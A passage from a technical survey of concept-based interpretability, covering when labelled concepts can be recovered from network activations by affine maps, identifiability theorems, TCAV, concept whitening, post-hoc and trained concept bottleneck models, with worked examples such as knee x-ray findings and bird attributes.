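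The last hidden layer of ResNet-18, the network in the knee experiments, has 512 units, so a general affine map needs at least 513 labelled knees, or 5,130 labels for ten findings. Noisy labels raise the number of knees needed. With d units and n labelled knees, ordinary least squares adds an average squared error of about σ²(d + 1)/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, so keeping this error to a tenth of σ² takes about 5,130 knees. A yes-or-no label gives even less information than a noisy numerical one, since it only places an example on one side of a boundary.

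### When classification leaves only a linear map unknown

All of this presupposes that the network stores an affine mixture of the right factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that ordinary classification produces one under these assumptions:

- Each image comes from hidden factors that form a point z on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A continuous function turns z into the image, and no two points produce the same image.
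- Each class has a centre v on the sphere. Its members cluster around that centre with density proportional to exp(κ v·z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a round Gaussian.
- The centres are numerous and spread out enough for their weighted averages, with negative weights allowed, to reach every point of the d-dimensional space. That takes at least d + 1 classes.
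- All classes are equally common.
- The encoder has d output units followed by a linear class layer, and training reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss over the whole data distribution.

The encoder's output h(z) is then a linear map of the true factors, which is an affine map without the constants.

The proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. The log of the ratio between any two classes' probabilities must therefore be the same in the model as in the world. For classes i and j, with w for the class layer's weights, scaled to absorb a temperature constant, this gives

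(wᵢ − wⱼ)·h(z) = κ (vᵢ − vⱼ)·z

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the factors. Stacking the equations for d pairs of classes whose centres differ in independent directions gives Wh(z) = Vz. V is invertible because those directions are independent. Since the points z span all d dimensions, W must be invertible too, so h(z) = W⁻¹Vz.

The argument works for almost any classification task, whatever the classes are called, as long as every factor affects the class. If brightness had the same distribution in every class, no two centres would differ in brightness, and the equations would not determine it.

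In simulations, Reizinger and colleagues measured how well a linear map recovered the true factors, using R², the share of variance explained. With 100 classes, R² was 99.8% for five factors, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for twenty. It fell to 65.5% with five factors and much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10). These settings all satisfied the assumptions about the data, so the drops probably came from training on 1,000 samples, which falls well short of the ideal optimum. When the factors broke an assumption, R² was still 99.6% if they followed a normal distribution around each centre, but 85.4% if they followed a Laplace distribution.

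They then used DisLib, a group of image datasets with known factors, which includes the dSprites shapes. They trained networks to predict only the object's category and tested whether a linear map could recover the other factors.

| Factor | Correlation, from raw pixels | Correlation, from the trained image network |
|---|---|---|
| Position, dSprites | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Scale, dSprites | 0.62 | 0.92 |
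| Object size, Shapes 3D | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Viewing angle, Shapes 3D | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Vertical position, MPI 3D (real photographs) | 0.44 | 0.71 |

These correlations are high, but the theorem does not explain all of them. In dSprites every shape appears equally often at every position, so position carries no information about the class and the third assumption fails. Something else must have preserved position, perhaps the structure of the network or the spare capacity of a 512-unit layer. An untrained network would have been a useful comparison.

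Reizinger and colleagues did include that comparison for ImageNet-X, a set of ordinary photographs that annotators labelled for factors such as pose and lighting. Linear classifiers on two standard networks predicted most of the factors significantly better than chance. Two of the factors, "darker" and "brighter", were predictable even from an untrained network. Performance above 50% on yes-or-no proxies is compatible with linear recovery, but it is a much weaker result than an R² of 99.8%.

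Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, remove the sphere and the restriction on width. They assume instead that the log-odds between any two classes are a weighted sum of the factors. The number of independent directions in which the factors change those odds, n′, then decides the outcome. An encoder with at least n′ units has, at the optimum, an output of the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where the class layer ignores ν(z) completely. The part that affects the classes is linear in the factors. The rest can be anything, and the position of a dSprites shape could be there. With fewer than n′ units, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In a test with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder fitted the class probabilities better than a linear one at two, four and six units, and from eight units on both fitted them almost perfectly.

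*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to language models, which in effect classify each text by its next word. It concludes that their representations are approximately linear in a way that lets a linear classifier separate a hidden concept's values, such as English and French. This means that suitable weights exist, but finding them still takes labels.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement between training runs from agreement with the true factors, and explains why training the same network twice does not test for the second. Two perfectly trained classifiers have the same last-layer representation up to a linear map, under much milder assumptions than those above. But if both runs store the cube of an object's size in one unit, they agree perfectly with each other,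 although no affine map of that unit gives the size.

### Recovering only the concepts someone asks for

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) aims to recover only the concepts of interest, not every factor behind the data. For example, a radiologist interested in ten findings doesn't need to know the angle of the x-ray beam. The paper defines a simple concept as a direction a in a hidden space, so that its value for an image with hidden coordinates Z is the weighted sum a·Z. This definition makes concepts linear but leaves open whether the data determine their directions.

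Their supervision consists of collections of images instead of a label on each image. One collection is unfiltered. For each of the others, somebody has selected images in which certain concepts are close to certain values, for example red objects of a particular shade. If the selection for size near a value t has Gaussian error with variance σ², then the log of the density in the filtered collection relative to the unfiltered one is

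−(s − t)²/(2σ²) + constant

A network that learns to tell the two collections apart has to compute this curve. If we filter again around a second value, t′, and compare the two filtered collections, the squared terms cancel. This leaves s(t − t′)/σ² plus a constant, which is the size s, scaled and shifted.

For n concepts the theorem needs at least n + 2 collections, and that many is typically enough. The number does not grow with the hidden space. Five concepts take about seven collections even if the images depend on 1,000 hidden coordinates, where earlier methods would have needed around 1,000. The other assumptions are that:

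- the function from hidden coordinates to images is differentiable and never maps two points to the same image;
- the concept directions are linearly independent;
- the filter values are sufficiently varied;
- for every two concepts, some collection filters on the first and not the second, and another does the reverse.

For these concepts, any two models that fit the data then agree on the hidden space up to a linear map, and on the concepts' values up to the order of the concepts and the scale and shift of each. The last assumption rules out another form of the s = b problem. The Gaussian selection error must also be independent of everything else in the image, which is a strong assumption when a person does the selecting. A radiologist selecting knees with spurs violates it if they select them more readily when the bone nearby is thickened.

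On synthetic data with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden coordinates, R² was between 0.94 and 0.99. Rajendran and colleagues also used the framework to steer LLaMA, a language model, towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. For this experiment, they assumed that the model already stored truthfulness linearly, so the gain does not test the theorem.

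The proofs for clusters and for filtered collections both compare groups of images through the log of a density ratio. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this shared step into a general framework. In its running example, an observed attribute reweights the distribution of the hidden concepts by a factor exp(λ·c), where c is the vector of concepts and λ depends on the attribute. If the differences between the observed values of λ span the concept space, the concepts are identifiable up to an affine map. If the two concepts are size and brightness and they always shift together, the differences span only one of the two dimensions, so the condition is not met.

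### When only the order and the scales are unknown

Some methods recover the correct axes without any labels, which are then needed only to identify which factor each unit represents. One approach is to forbid negative activations. This excludes the unit z₂ = s − b, which is negative whenever brightness exceeds size. It still allows s + b, but Zhou and Klindt prove that adding a preference for small activations removes such mixtures as well, provided that the factors are non-negative with exponential distributions in each class and the layer has exactly as many units as factors.

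A simplified calculation shows why. Let s and b be independent with mean 1 and variance 1, and hold each unit's variance at 1. A unit that stores only size, s, has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that stores (s + b)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its average squared activation is 1 + 2 = 3 and it is penalized more. In experiments, the units did converge to single factors, though slowly, and the result degraded substantially when the factors could be negative.

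Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for weighted sums of the units that are as statistically independent as possible. Nelson and colleagues show that it can remove much of the remaining linear ambiguity, leaving only the order and signs of the units unknown. Removing correlation alone would not resolve this ambiguity, because s + b and s − b are uncorrelated whenever s and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance. ICA relies on the factors being independent, but arthritic findings tend to occur together.

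In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all. They assume that the language model encodes concepts linearly, and look for axes such that each pair differs on as few of them as possible. In the size and brightness example, z changes by (1, 1) if only size changes by 1, and by (1, −1) if only brightness does. Both units change each time, but only one would change on the correct axes, so counting the changes identifies those axes without anyone saying which concept changed. The proof requires that no two concepts always change together, which is the same condition as before.

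Suppose such a method has succeeded and the units are, for example, M₁ = −2b and M₂ = 5s. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) work out how many labelled examples are needed to learn that size is 0.2 times the second unit. They assume that an earlier training stage has recovered the causal variables behind the images, though possibly in a different order and with each variable separately transformed. They also assume that the expert's concepts are these variables.

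Their estimator expands each unit into p features. One feature is enough if the concept is a rescaled copy of the unit, and several can describe a curve. For each concept, a regression on all the features of all d units then minimises

mean squared error + λ√p × (‖β₁‖ + … + ‖β_d‖)

where βⱼ holds the weights on unit j's features, ‖βⱼ‖ is their length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the Group Lasso. Penalising the length, and not its square, means that even a small weight has a real cost, so units that contribute little to the fit get weights of exactly zero, a whole group at a time. The length of each group that remains measures how strongly the unit is connected to the concept. A final step matches concepts to units one to one so that the total length is as large as possible.

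To estimate the weights to within E, it is sufficient to have

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ))/E²

labelled examples, where σ² is the noise variance, δ the permitted probability of failure, and c a constant that grows with the correlation between units. The number of units d appears only inside a logarithm. Take one feature per unit, a true weight of 1, noise of 0.1, correlations of at most 1/28 and 95% confidence. The bound is then about 2,500 examples for ten units and about 4,500 for a thousand. A general affine map goes from 11 to 1,001 at the least.

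The bound requires low correlation between units; with one feature per unit, no two may correlate by more than 1/14 (about 0.07). The labels "wheel" and "metallic" correlated far more than this in the training images of Farhadi and colleagues. In simulations, Fokkema and colleagues found that the estimator tolerates considerably more correlation than the theorem allows and needs far fewer examples.

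They also tested it on encoders that recover the variables imperfectly. The first dataset has ten causally related variables scrambled by a random network, and the second has rendered images of 3D objects. DMS-VAE and iVAE are encoders trained without concept labels, and DMS-VAE comes from the same earlier work as the first dataset. These are the results for the linear estimator:

| Data and encoder | Labelled examples | Share of concepts matched to the wrong unit | R² |
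|---|---|---|---|
| Ten variables, DMS-VAE | 20 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Ten variables, DMS-VAE | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Ten variables, iVAE | 20 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Ten variables, iVAE | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 3D objects, iVAE | 20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 3D objects, iVAE | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The first row is encouraging, but it barely tests the logarithm, because with ten units even a general affine map needs only 11 noise-free examples. The fourth row matters more for anyone reading the scores. With 10,000 labelled examples, every concept was matched to the right unit, but the matched units explained only 28% of the variance. Replacing the linear fit with a small neural network raised this only to 31%, so curvature was not the main problem. The label on such a unit is correct in the sense that no other unit fits better, but a person who relied on the unit's value would often be wrong.

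### When no affine map will do

**Curved and circular features.** If a unit stores the logarithm of an object's size, the regression has to include a curve, and the d + 1 count no longer applies. Angles are harder to recover. A network can store an angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which sensibly places 1° and 359° close together. Although this pair determines the angle, the best affine prediction of θ has an R² of only about 0.61 when angles are spread evenly around the circle. Reizinger and colleagues left orientation and other periodic factors out of their DisLib tests for this reason. The 3D images in the table above vary in rotation and hue, which are both circular. This may partly explain why the neural network's R² there was 0.74, compared with 0.48 for the linear estimator.

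When a layer has fewer dimensions than factors, an affine map can fail to recover the factors even if the layer's activations determine them. Suppose two units store three factors as z₁ = p + r and z₂ = q + r, and at most one factor is present at a time. Then r is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1). An affine map that returns 0 at the first three points must return 0 everywhere, so it gets (1, 1) wrong. A method that looks for the explanation with the fewest active factors gets all four right. Zhou and Klindt prove that this approach works when the factors are sparse enough relative to the way the layer combines them. In their simulations, such a method, given labels, recovered the factors almost perfectly, while a plain linear fit reached an R² of only about n′/n, where n′ is the number of dimensions and n the number of factors. With 20 factors in 10 dimensions, that would be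 0.5. A poor linear fit is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

**Factors the network never learned.** A classifier that separates objects of ordinary size from very large or very small ones needs only the squared distance from the average size. If it stores nothing else, no map, affine or otherwise, can tell the large objects from the small ones. We cannot tell from high accuracy whether this has happened. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows why by appending an extra quantity to a representation and giving it zero weight in the class layer. The quantity is then easy to read off, but every prediction is the same with or without it. The theorems about classification still hold, because they cover only the factors that change the odds between classes. If the task does not need a concept, researchers have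 to test the representation directly to find out whether it contains that concept.

A person's concept may combine the factors in a way that no weighted sum can express, such as the ratio of an object's height to its width. A more flexible map can recover such a concept. But no map from the image can recover a label that depends on information outside the image, as the filled-in zeros in the knee labels do. Two x-rays with the same faint sclerosis can have different labels because of the state of the other knee, or because of a visit years later.

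## Experiments that re-map the axes of trained networks

The theorems about affine maps assume ideal training on data that meet strict conditions. Experiments on real networks show how much re-mapping recovers when those conditions don't hold exactly. Re-mapping needs far fewer labels than training a bottleneck, and it works on networks that somebody else has trained.

### Reading off a direction

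The least invasive method leaves the network unchanged. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with two sets of pictures, one of striped things and one chosen at random. They record the network's activations z at one layer for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector for "striped". The weighted sum v·z works as a concept score.

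Kim and colleagues used these vectors to ask whether a network's decision depends on a concept. Let h(z) be the network's score for "zebra", as a function of the activations. For one picture, the sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

S = ∇h(z)·v

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move along v. The fraction of zebra pictures with a positive S is the TCAV score. Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

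They also built a test with an approximately known answer. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, varying how often the captions matched the pictures. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, one type of aneurysm scored highly for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. This was consistent with the network's errors, as it often graded mild cases as moderate.

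A concept vector reflects whatever its example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the example pictures.

There is also a difficulty with the derivative itself, because the direction that reads a concept need not be the direction that changes it. Suppose a network stores size s and brightness b as

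z₁ = s

z₂ = s + b

The first unit alone gives the size, so the concept vector for size is (1, 0). Moving the activations along it raises z₁ and leaves z₂ unchanged, so brightness, which is z₂ − z₁, falls by as much as size rises. If the class depends only on brightness, then h = z₂ − z₁ and the sensitivity to "size" is −1 for every picture. The TCAV score is 0, and the effect would be significant under the t-test although size has no influence on the class. Changing size alone means moving along (1, 1), and finding that direction requires knowing how the network stores brightness.

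Koh and colleagues raise the same problem for corrections. Even if a weighted sum of units predicts bone spurs well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only the network's estimate of spurs changes.

### Replacing the class layer

A post-hoc concept bottleneck gets round this by discarding the network's own class layer. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, find a vector cᵢ for each concept with a linear classifier, using 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The concept score is the projection

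scoreᵢ = (z·cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖²

A new linear layer then predicts the class from these scores alone. A penalty in its training loss pushes most of its weights to zero, so a person can read the few that remain. To correct a concept, the user overwrites its score, as in an ordinary bottleneck model.

The concept images can come from outside the training data. For everyday photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concepts such as "snow" and "stripes" from Broden, a separate annotated collection. For skin lesions, they took eight dermatological concepts from another medical dataset. With CLIP, a concept's vector can come from a written phrase instead of images.

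They also tried to make up for missing concepts by adding a residual, a linear function of all the activations, which they fitted last.

| Task | Concepts | Original network | Post-hoc bottleneck | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100, finer classes | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB birds | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
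| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, ISIC | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The first three rows give accuracy. The last two give the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. The residual recovers most of the lost performance, but it lets the class prediction bypass the concepts, which usually makes correcting the concepts less effective.

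On CUB, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model on top of the same frozen network. It reached an accuracy of 0.629 with concept labels for every training image, and it needed about 20 times as many annotations as the post-hoc model to match that model's accuracy. However, all these figures measure class predictions, and accurate class predictions do not show that the score for "blue-whitish veil" rises when a lesion has a veil.

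An editing experiment gives some indirect evidence about the scores. In each of ten tests, one class always appeared with the same companion in training, such as tables with dogs, but without it at test time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the companion's weight for that class to zero, such as the weight of "dog" for "table", and scaled up the others to compensate. Average accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.750, compared with 0.859 after retraining on pictures like those in the test. The "dog" score was evidently related to dogs. But removing the weight without rescaling gave only 0.686, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the rescaling. In models with a residual, the edit raised accuracy less, from 0.657 to 0.713, presumably because the residual still carried information about the dog.

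### Decorrelating and rotating a layer

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) argue that an ordinary layer may have no clearly distinct directions for different concepts. If its activations all lie far from the origin, for example, the vectors towards "bed" and "airplane" point almost the same way. Their concept whitening module therefore changes the network itself, reshaping the layer's activations before assigning concepts to its axes.

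Whitening subtracts the mean activation μ and multiplies by a matrix W:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Afterwards every axis has variance 1 and no two axes correlate. This remains true after any rotation, so the method is free to choose the rotation that best fits the concepts. It looks for perpendicular axes q₁, …, q_k that maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ·ψ(z) over the examples of concept j)

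Training alternates between 20 batches in which the network learns to classify with the rotation fixed, and one step that aligns the rotation more closely with the concepts while everything else is fixed. The module replaces a normalisation layer that most image networks already have, and a trained network needs only one more pass through its training data after the replacement.

In the example with z₁ = s and z₂ = s + b, suppose size and brightness are independent and each has variance 1. The axes (s, b) are then uncorrelated, but so are mixtures such as (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2, so decorrelation alone does not determine which pair to use. Labelled examples of large objects and bright objects single out the readable pair, (s, b). Moving along the resulting size axis does not change brightness, whereas moving along the concept activation vector did.

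Chen and colleagues tested the module on Places365, a dataset of scenes, using objects from another dataset as concepts. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet-18 and from 54.7% to 54.9% for ResNet-50. There was little reason to expect a loss, because they named only three axes at a time and the class layer still received all the others, which also means the module is not a bottleneck. Whitening separated the concepts much more clearly. With seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between examples of different concepts was about 0.74 in a standard network and 0.05 after whitening.

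Separated axes can still have the wrong meaning. When Chen and colleagues put the module at the second layer, the pictures with the highest values on the "airplane" axis generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. With the module at the sixteenth layer, they showed airplanes. An early layer cannot compute "airplane", so the rotation aligns the axis labelled "airplane" with the closest feature that the layer can compute.

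Correlated concepts cause a different error, which better features would not remove. Whitened axes must be uncorrelated, but "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in the training images of Farhadi and colleagues. Suppose a layer stores both concepts perfectly, scaled to variance 1, and the rotation makes the two axes match their concepts as closely as possible overall. The best "wheel" axis is then

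1.31 × wheel − 0.55 × metallic

The unit has a high correlation with "wheel" (0.92), but painting a wooden wheel to look metallic would lower the wheel score. This violates D1, the condition that a unit must not respond to other concepts. A bottleneck model has no such constraint, so its wheel and metal scores can correlate as much as the labels do.

### Probes against networks trained on the concepts

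Koh and colleagues directly compared re-mapping with training on the concepts. They trained standard networks on the knee grades and bird species without concept labels, fitted a linear probe for each concept, and measured the errors on held-out images.

| Measure | Linear probe on a standard network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, share of concept labels wrong | 0.093 | 0.034 |
| Birds, average F1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
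| Knees, root mean square error | 0.680 | about 0.53 |
| Knees, average correlation with the labels | 0.72 | 0.84 |

For the knees, Koh and colleagues scaled each finding to a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, so an error of 0.68 means the probe explained roughly 54% of the variance in the radiologists' ratings, against about 72% for the bottleneck models. They probed the network at several depths and reported the best result, from the end of the last ResNet block, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the probe's higher error. They also probed a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own supposedly interpretable units without labels, and it did no better, with an error of 0.676.

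A plausible reason is that a network trained only on the grade can discard information about where the spurs are without losing accuracy, and no later map can recover that information.

The bird result needs a different explanation, because the information was there. Anyone who knows the species can look up its 112 pooled CUB labels. The standard network named the wrong species for 17.5% of the test photographs. Even if each of those mistakes made half of the 112 answers wrong, looking up the predicted species would produce an error of only

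0.175 × 0.5 ≈ 0.088

which is below the probe's 0.093. Real confusions are mostly between similar birds, so the true figure would be lower still. The activations therefore determined the labels better than the linear probe could read them. For the birds, Koh and colleagues probed only the layer that feeds the species prediction, and an earlier layer might have done better.

The bird data are a poor test of whether a network has human concepts, because the concept labels can be inferred from the species. The knee comparison is better evidence that training on concepts adds something. There, re-mapping recovered most of what the bottleneck models learned, leaving a moderate gap.

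### Fitting a network to people's sense of similarity

Like labels, people's odd-one-out choices can determine a map. In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that least belongs. They don't have to name the feature that decided their choice, so the task can capture distinctions that have no agreed word.

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Network Representations Using Human Similarity Judgments*, fitted an affine map to millions of such choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. The map sends each activation vector z to Wz + b, and the similarity of pictures i and j is the dot product of the results:

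Sᵢⱼ = (Wzᵢ + b)·(Wzⱼ + b)

If a person picks k as the odd one out, i and j are the most similar pair. The model gives this choice the probability

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

and training maximises the log of this probability over all the choices. A network with hundreds or thousands of units gives W a very large number of entries, so the loss also includes the penalty

λ‖W − aI‖²

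where I is the identity matrix and a is the average of W's diagonal entries. The penalty keeps the map close to a plain rescaling unless the judgments give a reason to depart from it.

For networks trained on images with captions, the map raised agreement with people from roughly half of the triplets to about 60%. Chance is a third, and no model can exceed about two-thirds because people disagree with one another. But fitting the judgments alone disturbed the fine structure of the representation and made the network worse at other tasks, so Muttenthaler and colleagues added a term that preserves each picture's close neighbours. The combined map kept most of the agreement and improved both anomaly detection and learning from a few examples.

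A follow-up in *Nature*, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025), used a network re-mapped in this way to produce similarity judgments for a much larger set of images, then fine-tuned other vision networks to reproduce them. The fine-tuned networks agreed better with people on fine distinctions and broad categories, and generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of image.

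These gains show that a representation is better arranged, but they give no information about its individual axes. For any rotation Q, replacing W with QW and b with Qb leaves every dot product unchanged, because QᵀQ = I. For example, three objects might have size and brightness values of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 1). The dot product is 6 for the first and second objects, 13 for the first and third, and 7 for the second and third, so the second is the odd one out. The dot products are the same on the axes (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2. A model could therefore reproduce every human choice on either set of axes, although only the size and brightness axes are readable.

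The penalty is smallest for the rotations closest to the network's original axes, but those axes had no names. A network that matches human similarity judgments therefore still needs concept labels before anyone can interpret or correct its units.

### Why random directions can classify as well as named ones

Post-hoc bottlenecks have a more basic problem, which follows from two lines of algebra. If the concept scores are Wz and the class layer has weights V, the model computes

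V(Wz) = (VW)z

This is a single linear map from activations to classes. Now let U be the weights of the best linear classifier that uses the activations directly, with no concepts. If there are at least as many concepts as units, and the concept directions span the whole space, there is a matrix W⁺ for which W⁺W = I. Setting V = UW⁺ gives

VWz = UW⁺Wz = Uz

The bottleneck then makes exactly the same predictions as the classifier without one. This holds whatever the directions mean, as long as they span the space, which random directions do with probability 1.

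For example, take the earlier network that stores z₁ = s + b and z₂ = s − b, and a class score of 2s + b, which equals 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. Choose two arbitrary directions, (1, 2) and (1, 0), and call them "beak shape" and "wing colour". For an object with z = (4, 2), the scores are 8 and 4. A class layer with weights 0.25 and 1.25 gives

0.25 × 8 + 1.25 × 4 = 7

which is the correct class score. The explanation "mostly because of wing colour" is nonsense, and the accuracy is perfect.

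Real bottlenecks often have fewer concepts than units, but random directions can still preserve the information in the activations. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that m random directions are enough if the activations occupy only an m-dimensional subspace. This remains true when the scores pass through a reversible function such as tanh, provided the class predictor can undo it. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the number of units.

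They tested this on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Published methods with real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions, even with the usual sparsity penalty on the class layer. The accuracies in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' table are therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

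In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave linear bottlenecks concept lists made of random strings, such as "yeoxs", or of vocabulary from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The models still classified photographs from 100 ImageNet categories with more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same activations. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant and that the model's behaviour does not depend on the concept set. However, a short concept list can still restrict what the class layer computes, so the second conclusion does not hold for every list.

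They fix this by adding a non-linear function between two layers of the concept encoder, so that the linear maps no longer combine into one. With sensible concepts, accuracy fell from 87.96% to 82.27%, and training the class layer to imitate an ordinary classifier raised it to about 85.5%. With meaningless concepts, the non-linear model's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points.

So the choice of concepts now affects accuracy, which is an improvement. Even with gibberish concepts, though, accuracy was about 60% on 100 categories, where guessing would give 1%. A non-linear encoder makes it harder for the class layer to recover the original activations, but the scores can still carry information that the concept names don't describe. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage.

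### Checking an axis without letting the class layer adapt

All these failures go unnoticed because the class layer learns to use whatever scores it receives. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replaced it with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. They could do this on Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, because the true concepts and the rule are both known. They learned the concept directions from four collections of images and applied them to pictures of single objects.

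| Images used to learn the directions | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained class layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

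The first row is the best case for re-mapping. With labels from the right images, a frozen network's axes can be turned into concepts that a fixed rule can use without error. In the last row, the concept classifiers were 98% accurate on the images used to teach them "striped", but their directions were badly wrong for the task, and none of this error showed in the results from the trained class layer.

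The second row shows a milder error. These directions were almost the same as the correct ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, yet 30% of the yes-or-no answers were wrong. The cut-off between yes and no had probably shifted, which a few labels from the task could correct. Post-hoc methods are meant to avoid using such labels, but one can check for the problem without them by training a classifier to tell the two collections of images apart from their activations. Across the pairs of collections that Schmalwasser and colleagues compared, concept errors were larger when a classifier could do this more easily, with a correlation above 0.9.

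Nobody has an exact rule for grading real x-rays from their findings, but independent training comes close to the same test because the class layer never adapts to the predicted scores. A post-hoc bottleneck can also be trained this way if some of the task's images have both concept and class labels. Passing the test would show that the scores can replace the labels on similar images. It would not show whether a re-mapped "spur" score depends on the spur itself or on something that accompanies spurs in that hospital's x-rays, and the same is true for a bottleneck trained on the concepts from the start.

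## Experiments on accuracy and on correcting concepts by hand

The case for training on concepts from the start rests largely on two results from Koh and colleagues (2020). Bottleneck models predicted about as well as ordinary networks, and their predictions improved when someone corrected their concept scores. Later work has made corrections much more efficient, but has also found that under some conditions, replacing a wrong concept score with the right one makes the prediction worse.

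### Accuracy, data and backgrounds

Koh and colleagues compared the three training schemes with two networks that do not use concepts to predict the class. The standard network learns only the class, while the multitask network also learns the concepts.

| Model | Knees, root mean square error of the grade | Birds, share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
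| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On the knee task, where grades run from 0 to 3, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network. The multitask network showed most of the same improvement, so much of the gain probably came from the extra labels and little from the bottleneck itself. On the bird task, the jointly trained bottleneck model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, and the other two training schemes were more than six points less accurate. The multitask network was the most accurate of all, which suggests that the concept labels improved accuracy on this task and the bottleneck reduced it.

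The knee models also needed fewer x-rays. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. But each x-ray came with ten findings as well as a grade, so the sequential model used nearly three times as many labels in total (0.25 × 11 = 2.75). Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a doctor already looking at an x-ray can note its findings with little extra effort. On the birds, the joint model had only a slight advantage over the standard network when data were scarce.

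They also worked out a simple case in which concepts save data. The input has d dimensions, the k concepts are noisy weighted sums of it, and the class is a noisy weighted sum of the concepts. With a large training set, the error that comes from having only finitely many examples is smaller for an independent bottleneck than for a standard model, by a factor of at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

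where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the class and the concepts. For ten concepts, 1,000 dimensions, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the class, it is about 0.5.

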